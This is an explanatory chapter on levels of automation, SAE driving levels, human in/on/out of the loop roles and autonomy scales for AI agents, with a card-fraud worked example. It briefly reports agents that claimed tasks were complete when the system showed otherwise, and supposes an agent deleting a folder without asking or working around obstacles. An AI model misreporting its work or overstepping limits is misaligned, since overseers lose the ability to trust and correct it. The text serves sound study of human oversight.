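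### A worked example: card fraud

Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day. A model gives each payment a fraud score, and the system approves all but the 500 most suspicious. For those, it recommends blocking the card, and an analyst decides. The table rates the handling of a suspicious payment on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

| Function | What the system does | Level | What the bank should test |
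|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects the amount, merchant, place and card history; analysts can look them up | 8 | Whether data arrive late or go missing |
| Analysing information | Computes a fraud score and always shows it to the analyst | 7 | How often the score is wrong, and for whom |
| Selecting a decision | Recommends a block, which the analyst may reject | 4 | Whether analysts catch bad recommendations |
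| Carrying it out | Blocks the card once the analyst has decided, and confirms this to her | 7 | Whether the right card stops working, and whether staff can undo the block |

The average of the four levels, 6.5, is misleading because the system can't block any card until an analyst agrees. Rounding down would mean that the system blocks a card unless somebody stops it in time, and rounding up would mean that it blocks cards and tells the analyst afterwards.

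Suppose the bank sends its analysts home at night and lets the system block cards by itself, with a report in the morning. The decision function rises from 4 to 7, and the average rises by 0.75. This matters to a customer whose card is blocked overnight, because nobody has looked at her case. But the average would rise just as much if the bank instead only automated some typing. For instance, software could submit the block orders that analysts now submit themselves and confirm that it has done so, which would raise the last function from 4 to 7.

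Using the level of the decision function alone as the system's single number is better than using an average, but it would still mislead, because level 4 describes only the 500 payments that reach an analyst. The system approves the other 999,500 without anyone's involvement, and staff can find out about them only by looking them up, so for those payments the decision function is at level 8. If a thief's purchases get low scores, no analyst will see them. The bank could truthfully say that a person decides on every block, but a customer would learn nothing from this about the frauds that the system lets through.

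The four-function model therefore needs a further division by type of decision, and sometimes by time of day. Assigning levels also requires judgement. An engineer could reasonably rate the first function at level 9 if the software chose which missing data to report.

### Levels of driving automation

The most widely used scale in public life applies to cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association that publishes the scale, sets out six levels according to the roles of the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. It rests on three further terms:

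- The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic, such as steering, braking and watching the road. It excludes planning the trip.
- The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of its operating conditions. Someone or something must then either continue driving or bring the vehicle to a state of minimal risk, for instance by stopping it.
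- The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather.

Most of the examples in the table come from ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a technically equivalent edition of the standard.

| Level | Who drives | Who performs the fallback | Operating conditions | Example |
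|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver | The driver | No automation to limit | An ordinary car |
| 1 | The driver, with sustained help in either steering or speed | The driver | Limited | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The driver, who supervises while the system handles both | The driver | Limited | Lane and distance keeping on a highway |
| 3 | The system | A user who must be ready to take over | Limited | Driving in a motorway traffic jam |
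| 4 | The system | The system | Limited | A taxi service within a mapped area |
| 5 | The system | The system | Any that a human driver could manage | A car that its owner sends to the airport to collect her family |

The last example is still hypothetical. According to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a reference article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, no system had reached level 5 by early 2026.

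A level describes a feature while it is in use, so one car can operate at level 2 on a country road and level 3 on a motorway. It also describes the person's role as designed, whatever she does in practice. SAE gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and doesn't watch the road. She is still the driver, and the feature is still at level 1. The level therefore doesn't show whether people perform their assigned roles.

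Operating conditions matter as much as the level of automation. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes level 3 systems that, until recently, worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways and at up to 60 km/h. Cars with "level 2+" systems, an unofficial industry label, steer themselves on highways and change lanes without a command from the driver, who remains responsible. A level 2+ system may be useful on far more journeys than a level 3 system. The higher level means only that the driver may stop supervising in conditions the manufacturer allows.

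Whether drivers may take their hands off the wheel depends on local law as well as on the level of automation, but popular descriptions obscure this. Kommersant, for example, labels level 2 "hands off" and level 3 "eyes off", but S&P Global reports that mainland China prohibits hands-free driving at both level 2+ and level 3.

The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is less clear than it looks in the table. SAE Update (2021) explains that, under the 2021 revision, a level 3 system may perform some of the fallback itself and a level 4 system may send some alerts to people in the vehicle. For example, a level 3 car may stop in its lane if the user fails to respond. The level 3 design still relies on the user to respond, whereas a level 4 vehicle has to reach a safe state even if everyone on board is asleep.

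Emergency braking has no SAE level. The standard covers systems that perform at least part of the driving task on a sustained basis, while emergency braking intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. Excluding it is sensible in a classification of drivers' roles, but the lack of a level doesn't mean that people can supervise a system, because it can still act faster than any driver could respond.

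At levels 4 and 5, the top of the scale, passengers have no driving role, but people in a control centre may still support the vehicle. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published guidance in August on training these remote assistants (AVSC, 2026).

### Scales for AI in general

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a framework for classifying AI systems in 2022. It reduces the division of labour between person and system to four levels of "action autonomy". At the first level, the system can't act on its output, and a person uses or ignores it. At the second, the system acts if a person agrees. At the third, it acts unless a person vetoes the action, and at the fourth, it acts without human involvement. Action autonomy is one of many criteria in the framework. Others include who uses the system, whom it affects and whether those people can opt out or seek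 redress, so the framework covers exposure, which Sheridan and Verplank's scale omits.

ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology from the same year, bases its levels of automation on those used for driving. They run from no automation, through assistance and partial, conditional and high automation, to full automation, in which the system performs its entire mission without outside intervention. The standard places autonomy above these levels and reserves the term for systems that can change their own goals or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight.

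This use of "autonomy" is much stricter than the usual one. A driverless taxi that never needed help would be fully automated under ISO/IEC 22989 but not autonomous, because its operator decides where it drives and for what purpose. The OECD would give the same taxi its highest grade of action autonomy. SAE International avoids the problem by deprecating the term "autonomous", along with "self-driving". A company that calls its product "highly autonomous" should say which scale it means.

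### Criticisms of levels

In a 2012 report on autonomy in military systems, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy altogether. The board argued that levels focus designers on the computer when they should be thinking about how the computer and its operators work together. It wanted designers to assign each function and responsibility explicitly, and to let the assignment vary with the phase of a mission and the rank of the people involved. For example, a drone might navigate alone on its way to an area and leave nearly everything to its crew once it arrives, so giving it a single level would be misleading.

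Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have either without the other, so "more autonomous" has no single meaning. They also argue that the levels don't form a proper order, because collecting data and choosing an action are different kinds of work, and automating the first isn't a lesser degree of automating the second.

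This objection seems decisive against rating a whole system with a single number, but weaker against a scale for one function in one situation. If a bank stops asking its analysts to approve blocks and instead informs them afterwards, the analysts have clearly lost influence over that decision, and it seems reasonable to say that the decision has become more automated.

Another criticism is that scales present human control and automation as a trade-off. *Reducing Human and AI Risk in Autonomous Systems* (Axelrod, 2023) shows a typical curve, on which the human share of decisions and actions shrinks as systems move from manual to autonomous. Axelrod calls its shape speculative. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejected the trade-off in 2020 and proposed separate dimensions for human control and computer automation. On his chart, a piano has high control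 and low automation, and an airbag has the reverse. A digital camera is high on both, since it sets the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer chooses the picture and can change the settings.

Shneiderman's chart is useful because designers may otherwise assume that automating anything means taking control from people. But the camera scores high on both dimensions partly because its score combines several functions. The photographer controls the composition and the camera controls the exposure, which the four-function approach could describe without a second dimension. His case is stronger for overrides. A photographer who can change the exposure has control over a function that normally runs automatically, and a scale that records only who usually performs the function leaves this out. In a low-contact system, however, an override is valuable only if someone can notice that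 it's needed.

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) are concerned with what the person involved would understand. According to Manheim and Homewood's *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), they review and endorse several criticisms of levels of automation: people lose awareness of the situation, the context changes, and levels handle trust poorly. A level specifies what a person may do, but their ability to do it well can change from hour to hour.

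Suppose a volcanic eruption closes several airports, and thousands of the bank's customers suddenly pay for hotels in foreign cities. The model classifies these payments as suspicious. An analyst who sees one card at a time, and hasn't heard about the eruption, may approve hundreds of wrongful blocks. The decision function stays at level 4 throughout, and her authority is unchanged.

Manheim and Homewood trace such failures to a simplified picture of decision-making. Models of levels tend to be based on a loop in which someone observes, orients herself, decides and acts, with the human either inside or outside it. The loop comes from the military strategist John Boyd, who placed most of the complexity in orientation, or making sense of what one has observed. Manheim and Homewood argue that levels focus on deciding and acting, while the failures that critics describe are largely failures of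 orientation. The analyst in the example makes the final decision without the one fact she needs to decide well.

This criticism is fair to Sheridan and Verplank's list but less fair to the four-function model, which grades analysis separately and makes situation awareness one of its main criteria. Still, a designer who considers awareness only once, before launch, won't learn that an eruption has made the analysts' screen inadequate, so the bank would have to keep checking how well its analysts understand what they are approving.

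### What levels are good for

Despite these criticisms, regulators and engineers keep using levels for good reasons. The law needs a reasonably clear point at which responsibility for a crash passes from the driver to the manufacturer. According to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable at level 3 and above. The level also determines which United Nations regulation applies. One covers driver assistance, requires constant monitoring of the driver and leaves her responsible, while another covers automated lane keeping at level 3. A description of every function in every situation would be more accurate, but it would be impractical for a driver to consult before taking her eyes off the road.

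Levels can also determine what a manufacturer has to build and test. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that China has released a mandatory national standard for autonomous driving systems. It covers levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*, an article on the Russian motoring site Motorpage. A level 3 car must be able to hand control to its driver immediately. Manufacturers must also explain the level, the system's limits and the driver's role, and outside certifiers will check compliance on test tracks, on roads and in simulation. The handover requirement follows from the definition of level 3, which relies on a person to take over, and any design that does so should be tested to see whether the handover works.

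Researchers also need levels, because they can't study the effect of automation without specifying how much of it there is. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber used a simulated control task to examine intermediate levels, which researchers had proposed as a way to keep operators involved and aware of the situation. Earlier studies had mostly compared a task done by hand with one done entirely by a machine. If an intermediate level does help, a designer needs a way to specify which one.

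The driving scale also has a drawback, because the change in liability at level 3 gives manufacturers an incentive to stay just below it. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its level 3 system from the updated 7 Series this year and that Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with the S-Class and EQS, while both companies bring level 2+ systems to market. Liability is only part of the explanation, since high costs, weak demand and slow regulation also contributed. The result is a growing number of cars that do most of the driving while the driver remains responsible for noticing their mistakes.

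Levels work best where the task is narrow and the standard specifies who must do what under what conditions. Driving meets these requirements better than most uses of AI. A bank could meet them too if it stated levels for particular decisions. For example, it could state that blocking a card is level 4 on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., with an analyst who can see the customer's recent travel. An auditor could test this claim by sending the analysts some wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject.

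## Humans in, on and out of the loop

Discussions of AI policy mostly use simpler terms than numbered levels, describing a human as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. Engineers, machine-learning researchers and policymakers apply these labels to different arrangements, and occasionally to opposite ones.

### Rival uses of the terms

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature, adjusts the heating and measures again. Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale, studied people who supervise more complex machines of this kind. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes his definition of supervisory control, in which operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop". The paper treats such a supervisor as a human in the loop, but many engineers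 would now say that she is on the loop, because the machine keeps running without her.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the newer engineering definitions. With a human in the loop, the system acts only with that person's approval. A human on the loop receives status updates and offers guidance while the system acts independently. With the human out of the loop, the system observes and acts by itself, "perhaps with some initial guidance from a human operator". That qualification is broad, since almost every system gets some initial guidance from somebody.

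The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI defined the terms differently in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Under its definitions, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considered impossible or undesirable in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation. A human in command can oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it. *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on systems whose autonomy can vary, describes all three as governance mechanisms that may help achieve oversight. It adds that "the loop" has widened in such settings to cover the system's entire life cycle.

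The Expert Group's definition of "in the loop" requires only that a person be able to intervene. A clerk who can stop any decision, but whose approval isn't needed for it to take effect, is in the loop by that definition and on the loop by the aerospace engineers' definition. Being "in command" is a different kind of role. A hospital board that can withdraw a diagnostic model is in command of it, even if no board member ever sees a diagnosis.

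In machine learning, "human in the loop" often refers to training. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes two common roles for the human, as a source of labels and as a source of expert knowledge. In active learning, a model selects the examples it is least certain about and asks a person to label them. Suppose an annotator labels 2,000 old card payments for a bank in March, and the model blocks cards by itself in April. A machine-learning researcher could correctly say that the bank built the model with a human in the loop, but a customer whose card stops working would probably take the phrase to mean that somebody had looked at her case.

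Natarajan and colleagues argue that many systems labelled "human in the loop" are better described as "AI in the loop". They distinguish the two by who has the authority to decide. A video recommender may accept corrections from people, but it still chooses what to show, so it has a human in the loop. In their other example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee pain, and an AI system suggests that she reconsider. She can explain that the pain is acute or change the prescription. Treatment would continue without the AI, so this is AI in the loop. The distinction affects how people should evaluate a system. Accuracy may be a fair measure for the recommender, but the physician's system should also be judged on whether it improves her decisions and her patients' health.

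*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) applies this usage to AI agents. It describes a system as moving from "AI in the loop" to "human in the loop" as the agent starts to make the routine decisions and calls people in only for risky, uncertain or exceptional ones. "Human in the loop" is therefore the more automated of the paper's two arrangements, while in aerospace it is the least automated of three.

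Other researchers have added prepositions. In *Preposition Salad*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) say inconsistent terms cause confusion about what kind of oversight people intend, and set out a framework to clarify them. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, their taxonomy also includes humans *over* the loop, who set a system's goals and constraints, and humans *under* the loop, whose behaviour the system controls or influences. "Under the loop" seems useful for describing a warehouse worker who takes every instruction from software, because "in the loop" would suggest that she had some power over it.

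Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor for deployed decision systems. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means sending her information, usually without expecting her to act, whereas a control loop sends instructions back to the machinery it measures. Most decision systems have no such return path; a lender's decision, for example, doesn't normally go back to every source of the applicant's data. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a human without disclosing what the human does. They advise readers who see "human in the loop" to ask whether it refers to training or to actual decisions, and what evidence there is that the person has any effect.

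### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux also think that the spatial metaphor hides more than it reveals, but they keep the labels and define them by cause and effect. Their definitions apply to a particular decision process while the system is in operation:

- A person is *in the loop* if, without her contribution, the process can't effectively produce a decision.
- A person is *on the loop* if the process produces decisions by default, but she can intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision, or to change the process itself.

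"By default" means that nobody outside the process intervenes. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate, which has to open before anything can pass, and call this role constitutive. They compare the person on the loop to a switch, which can redirect something already running, and call this role corrective.

The easiest way to apply the definitions is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. On the ten-level scale, approval (level 5) and a time-limited veto (level 6) differ in kind because, if the person doesn't respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but proceeds at level 6. Suppose all the bank's analysts are ill on a day when the model recommends blocking 500 cards. At level 5 all 500 cards keep working, including stolen ones. At level 6 the system blocks them all, including those of customers who are merely on holiday. Neither result is safer in general, so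 a deployer should choose between the levels partly by asking which would do less harm when nobody is available.

A supervisor who watches a decision and deliberately leaves it alone can belong to either category. She is a gate if the decision needs her endorsement to take effect, even if that endorsement is routine. Otherwise, her restraint makes no causal difference to the decision, though Baum and Laux add that her watching still has value because she would have stopped a defective one.

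The definition of a human in the loop, read literally, fits few workplaces. If a bank has twelve analysts and any of them can approve blocking a card, no single analyst is necessary, since a colleague would handle the case. The definition works better for roles than for individuals, because the system can't block a card without *some* analyst's approval.

Systems that refer only part of their work to people are harder to classify. The bank's fraud model sends only the 500 most suspicious payments a day to analysts. The analysts aren't in the loop of the whole process, because most decisions don't need them. They aren't on the loop either, because the process can't finish those 500 cases without them. Baum and Laux add that a person can be in the loop with respect to a particular outcome, as the analysts are for those 500 cases alone. A supervisor on the loop is also in the loop for any outcome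 she vetoes, which explains why the two roles look alike when she intervenes. For agents of the kind Cheng and Cheng describe, asking who is in the loop for each outcome seems more useful than labelling the whole system.

### Three times at which people can correct a system

Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop role by when correction happens. In *synchronous* correction, a person monitors the system and can intervene before a decision takes effect. In *asynchronous* correction, the person periodically reviews the system's work, for instance in daily logs, and changes its future behavior. In *anticipatory* correction, the person sets limits, permissions or norms before the system acts. Only synchronous correction can change an individual decision, since the other two change the process that produces later ones.

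Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied a case they classify as asynchronous. Over three months, eight tutors in a university statistics course reviewed anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. Because they reviewed conversations afterwards, noticing a wrong explanation did not directly help the student who had received it.

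The tutors' feedback might have helped later students, but the lecturer wanted to check its quality first, and the team used it to update the model only once. The tutors stayed unsure whether their interventions mattered. This is a borderline case for the definition, which requires a way for the person to actually change the process. For most of the semester, the tutors could do so only if the lecturer decided to use their feedback, so arguably he controlled the process and they supplied him with information.

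Anticipatory correction is meant for systems that act too often or too quickly for anyone to follow. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop the idea in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, using the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a research-group leader's correspondence an hour. If she approved every message, she would lose the benefit of having the agent. Vetoing bad messages wouldn't be enough either, because some failures appear only across many decisions. The agent might decline each of several meetings for a good reason, such as an occupied slot, and still turn away mostly students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. She considers supervising students an important part of her job, but she couldn't have detected the problem from any single refusal.

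Baum and colleagues therefore want her to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It covers the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to her. She later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda, perhaps by giving supervision requests priority. The modes can also work together, since the conditions she sets in advance can determine when she makes a decision in real time.

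The asynchronous and anticipatory modes can overlap. If the group leader reads last week's log on Monday and changes a rule for the coming week, she has corrected the system after some decisions and before others. Baum and Laux distinguish the modes by the question she asks, though she could easily ask both questions in the same half-hour. In a reactive review she asks whether a given decision was acceptable, and in an anticipatory one she asks whether the limits on possible decisions are adequate.

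### Why the answer depends on the process

The same person can hold several positions relative to the loop, even with a single machine. Baum and Laux give the example of a vehicle that drives itself but leaves some decisions to its driver.

| Process | If the driver does nothing | Her position |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the destination | The vehicle has no destination | In the loop |
| Changing lanes, with her confirmation | The vehicle stays in its lane | In the loop |
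| Choosing a route around traffic | The vehicle picks one itself | On the loop, since she can override the choice |
| Emergency braking | The vehicle brakes before she can react | On the loop in the anticipatory sense, if she can adjust settings such as the braking sensitivity |

The braking row shows a gap in the definition of a human on the loop. The definition requires only a possible course of events in which the person intervenes, and an extraordinarily lucky driver might press a pedal at exactly the right moment. Baum and Laux say that she is "not meaningfully" a synchronous supervisor because braking happens too fast. They evidently assume that the person must be able to intervene in practice, and the definition would be better if it included this condition. Otherwise a deployer could shorten a veto period from an hour to half a second and still claim to have a human on the loop.

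A process can also be defined too broadly. A coding agent does nothing overnight unless somebody starts it, so that person is in the loop if the process is "carry out this task", but not if it is "choose the next command". The owner of a database that the agent deletes will care about the command. Baum and Laux limit their account to systems in operation, which excludes the engineers who built the system, although their work was also necessary for everything it does. The limit doesn't exclude the person who starts the agent, because she acts at the beginning of operation. A claim about human involvement should therefore name the decision that affects people, and the narrower description will usually be more informative.

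### Whether the person judges independently

Causal position doesn't show how a person reaches her judgement, so Baum and Laux add a second dimension. Human and machine are *complementary* if the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. They are *hybrid* if the system's representations partly make up her judgement, so that she couldn't have formed it without them. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case and a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through an augmented-reality display are both in the loop, but the judge's relation to the system is complementary and the surgeon's is hybrid.

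The same contrast applies to humans on the loop. A warehouse operator who watches robots through cameras can judge that two of them are about to collide. A clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care may, over the years, adopt the system's criteria for danger. She can still override it, but she may no longer notice the kinds of patient it misses. Baum and Laux regard this as a matter of degree. It is a particular concern for supervisors, because they are less useful as a check if they miss the same cases as the system.

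### Approval without reading, and review in batches

A person who must click "approve" for each decision is in the loop even if she never reads any of them. She is a gate, because no decision is made without her click. This would be a defect in the account if "in the loop" implied a safeguard. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) does include a safeguard in its definition, which describes the practice as embedding human oversight directly in AI decision-making. Baum and Laux reject that implication and treat oversight as a demanding form of the on-the-loop role. Faas and colleagues, who adopt their taxonomy, write that a gate which people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all".

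It seems right to separate whether a person is in the loop from whether she exercises real judgement, because an investigator can then establish her position from the system's design before examining her conduct. If being "in the loop" required real judgement, two clerks with identical screens and powers would hold different positions depending on how tired they were. The drawback is that knowing a person is "in the loop" then provides almost no reassurance. Whether a clerk who never reads what is on her screen satisfies data protection law or the EU's AI Act is a separate legal question.

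If she gets bored and sets her computer to click "approve" automatically, decisions no longer wait for her, so she is no longer a gate. If she can still step in before they take effect, she is on the loop. The decisions and the log may be the same as before. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that a company can safely automate them, but it may also indicate that nobody was reading them. Before a company removes a gate on such evidence, it should find out how the reviewer responds to actions she ought to refuse.

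Baum and Laux class batch review as synchronous "with latency" if the reviewer can still stop a decision before it takes effect. For example, a welfare agency's software might draft 1,000 debt notices during the day, and an officer might review them at five o'clock, before any goes out. If the software sent each notice immediately and she read it a minute later, her review would be asynchronous despite the shorter delay.

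They discuss this example under the on-the-loop role, but they also describe decisions "released only after batch review", and by their own rule a mandatory sign-off is a gate. If the officer goes home before signing and the notices still go out at six, she is a switch. If the notices wait for her signature, she is a gate for all 1,000, even if she reads only 20 of them. People can also disagree about when a decision takes effect. The agency might say that a notice has no effect until the agency collects the money, and could then describe a review the following week as synchronous. A recipient who borrows money on the day she opens the letter would say that the notice had already affected her.

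### Limits set in advance, and what remains out of the loop

Suppose an electricity company sets limits for a grid controller on 1 September, and nobody changes them afterwards. On 30 September the controller cuts power to a district, within those limits. Under the aerospace definitions, the human would be out of the loop, because initial guidance doesn't count as involvement. If setting limits in advance does count, it is hard to see how humans could be out of the loop for any system, because somebody chose the limits of every system.

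Baum and Laux answer that setting limits in advance counts as corrective involvement only under three conditions. The person must set the limits while the system is in service, the limits must concern a specific deployment rather than the system's behaviour in general, and, most importantly, the person must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. They class a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as design. On this account, a threshold burned into a sealed chip by its manufacturer involves nobody in the chip's later decisions, while a limit that the electricity company can review and change may put one of its engineers on the loop.

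This leaves some systems out of the loop, but possibly very few. Providers can update most modern software, so if the ability to revise a limit were enough, nearly every neglected program would have a human on the loop. Baum and colleagues set a stricter standard in the follow-up paper, at least for oversight. The person has to actually inspect and revise, not just as a formality, and the revisions have to reach the system reliably and in time. By that standard, the grid controller has no anticipatory overseer if nobody reads its logs, even if the company's engineers could change its limits.

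Baum and colleagues concede that even the stricter standard can be abused, because documented limits and regular inspections can become theatre that satisfies a regulator without changing what the system does. They claim only that their requirements make such theatre easier to recognise. Inspection can also fail when the records are wrong. In a test they cite, some deployed agents reported a task as complete when the underlying system showed otherwise, so a person who read only the agents' reports would have seen no reason to revise anything. They conclude that if a high-risk agent needs anticipatory oversight and current technology can't support it, the deployer should postpone the deployment.

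Human involvement in a single decision can differ from involvement in the process that produces it. On 30 September nobody could have stopped the power cut, so humans were out of the loop for that decision. If an engineer reviews the controller every month and can change its limits, she is on the loop for the process that will make October's decisions. A resident who asks whether a human was involved should hear both descriptions and the date of the last review.

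## Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Autonomy scales for cars and undersea robots grade tasks that engineers specify in advance. An AI agent works out many of its steps as it goes, so nobody can list its decisions beforehand and give each one a level. Researchers have therefore proposed separate scales for agents, and the best known grades the role left to the user.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It names each of its five levels, L1 to L5, after the user's role.

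| Level | User's role | What the user can still do | Example from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plan the work, call on the agent for particular steps, and approve what it proposes before it acts | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Share the planning and the work, edit the agent's output, and take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Give advice, pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over | Gemini Deep Research |
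| L4 | Approver | Set conditions for approval beforehand, approve or refuse consequential actions, and help with obstacles such as a missing password | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5 | Observer | Read the activity log and switch the agent off | The AI Scientist, a system for automated research |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request. The user wants to know how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. Her agent can browse the web, run code and write documents.

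At L1, the user plans the project, even though the agent may be capable of planning all of it. For example, she decides to read reports first and look at data later. The agent suggests search terms when she opens a search engine, summarises a report when she clicks a button, and completes lines of code when she starts to plot a dataset.

At L2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. She gives the agent the reading and keeps the data analysis for herself. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells her and she decides to skip it. If the agent starts inventing references, she can take over.

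An L3 agent does most of the work on a task. In a research project, for example, the user can tell the agent to put off the data analysis until she has seen its research questions, and it rewrites the plan. It asks her which parts of the literature to explore further. She can comment on its document but can't freely edit it.

At L4, the agent shows the user its plan without asking for comments. It chooses the datasets and contacts the user only when, for example, a tool requires an access key. Before writing the report, it proposes a short bulleted document and asks the user to confirm. An L3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report.

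At L5, the user receives a finished report with code and figures. If the agent hits an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way around it. If the user sees in the log that the agent has misread a dataset, she can't tell the agent and can only shut everything down.

In the step to L5, the agent stops asking for help and the user loses the ability to correct it, but a developer could make these changes separately. An agent that never needs the user's help but accepts corrections at any moment has no obvious place on the scale, and it seems better than an L5 agent in nearly every situation.

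### Autonomy as a design choice

The model, the tools and the computer are the same in all five versions of the example. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency but a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

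The claim is most convincing at the lowest levels of autonomy, where a developer can write ordinary code that blocks every action until the user clicks. The block works however good or bad the model is. At higher levels, the design depends on the model's judgement. An L4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult. If the agent treats deleting a folder as routine tidying, it won't ask, and the user never gets to act as approver. A developer can list the actions that need approval, but this only protects against actions that somebody thought of in advance.

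### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body, such as a government institute or a non-profit organisation, should certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Each certificate would apply to one technical specification and one environment, so the developer would have to renew it after giving the agent a new tool for changing databases.

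A certificate of an agent's autonomy level would help developers who combine agents from several companies. If all the agents were at L1, each would wait to be assigned a task. If all were at L5, they might communicate so little that the system would be hard to steer or audit. A certificate would be less useful for judging danger. Feng and colleagues give the example of an L5 agent that earns money by itself and an L4 agent that could do the same after one simple approval. The two pose similar risks if users readily approve.

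"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches the required score, the evaluator rates it L5. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The help it needed determines its level.

This test fits badly with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. Suppose a developer builds a travel-booking agent that never asks anyone anything and books the wrong flight half the time. It is an L5 agent by design, but it would fail the first round, and the evaluator would then test it at lower levels even though its user cannot help it. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which depends on its skill and the difficulty of the tasks. A certificate that sets an upper limit on autonomy needs a different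 test, one that checks whether the agent ever goes ahead when its level requires it to ask.

Some organisations may use the levels without certificates. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that companies build for internal use, adopts all five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

Certifiers would also need an agreed standard. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. According to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims for people to adopt agents with confidence, and for agents to act securely on behalf of their users and work together across digital systems. The project's web page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, describes preparatory work in which NIST hosts technical meetings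 and analyses gaps to support industry-led standards. The initiative's stated aims don't include a common measure of autonomy, though work on security may require one.

### Other scales for agents

Other scales use some of the same words for different things. Morris and colleagues proposed levels of autonomy in 2023 as part of a framework for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, explains that the AI is a "consultant" at their level 2, where it plays a substantial part but only when a human calls on it. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the *user* is the consultant and the agent does most of the work.

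Two further scales grade the AI system rather than the user's role. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade how much the AI model determines what a program does. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) grades how independently an agent may act on the permissions it has. The last column of the table applies each scale to a coding agent that writes and runs programs but needs its user's approval for every step.

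| Scale | Lowest level | Highest level | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user operates the agent | The user observes | Low, probably L1 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model has no effect on the program's course | The model creates and runs new code | Highest level |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | A0: the agent only observes | A4: the agent acts and delegates authority to others | A2: it acts only after approval |

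The same agent ranks near the bottom of one scale, at the top of another and in the middle of a third. Mitchell and colleagues might object to their row, because elsewhere in the paper they describe fully autonomous agents as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and a requirement for approval is a constraint.

### Autonomy in use

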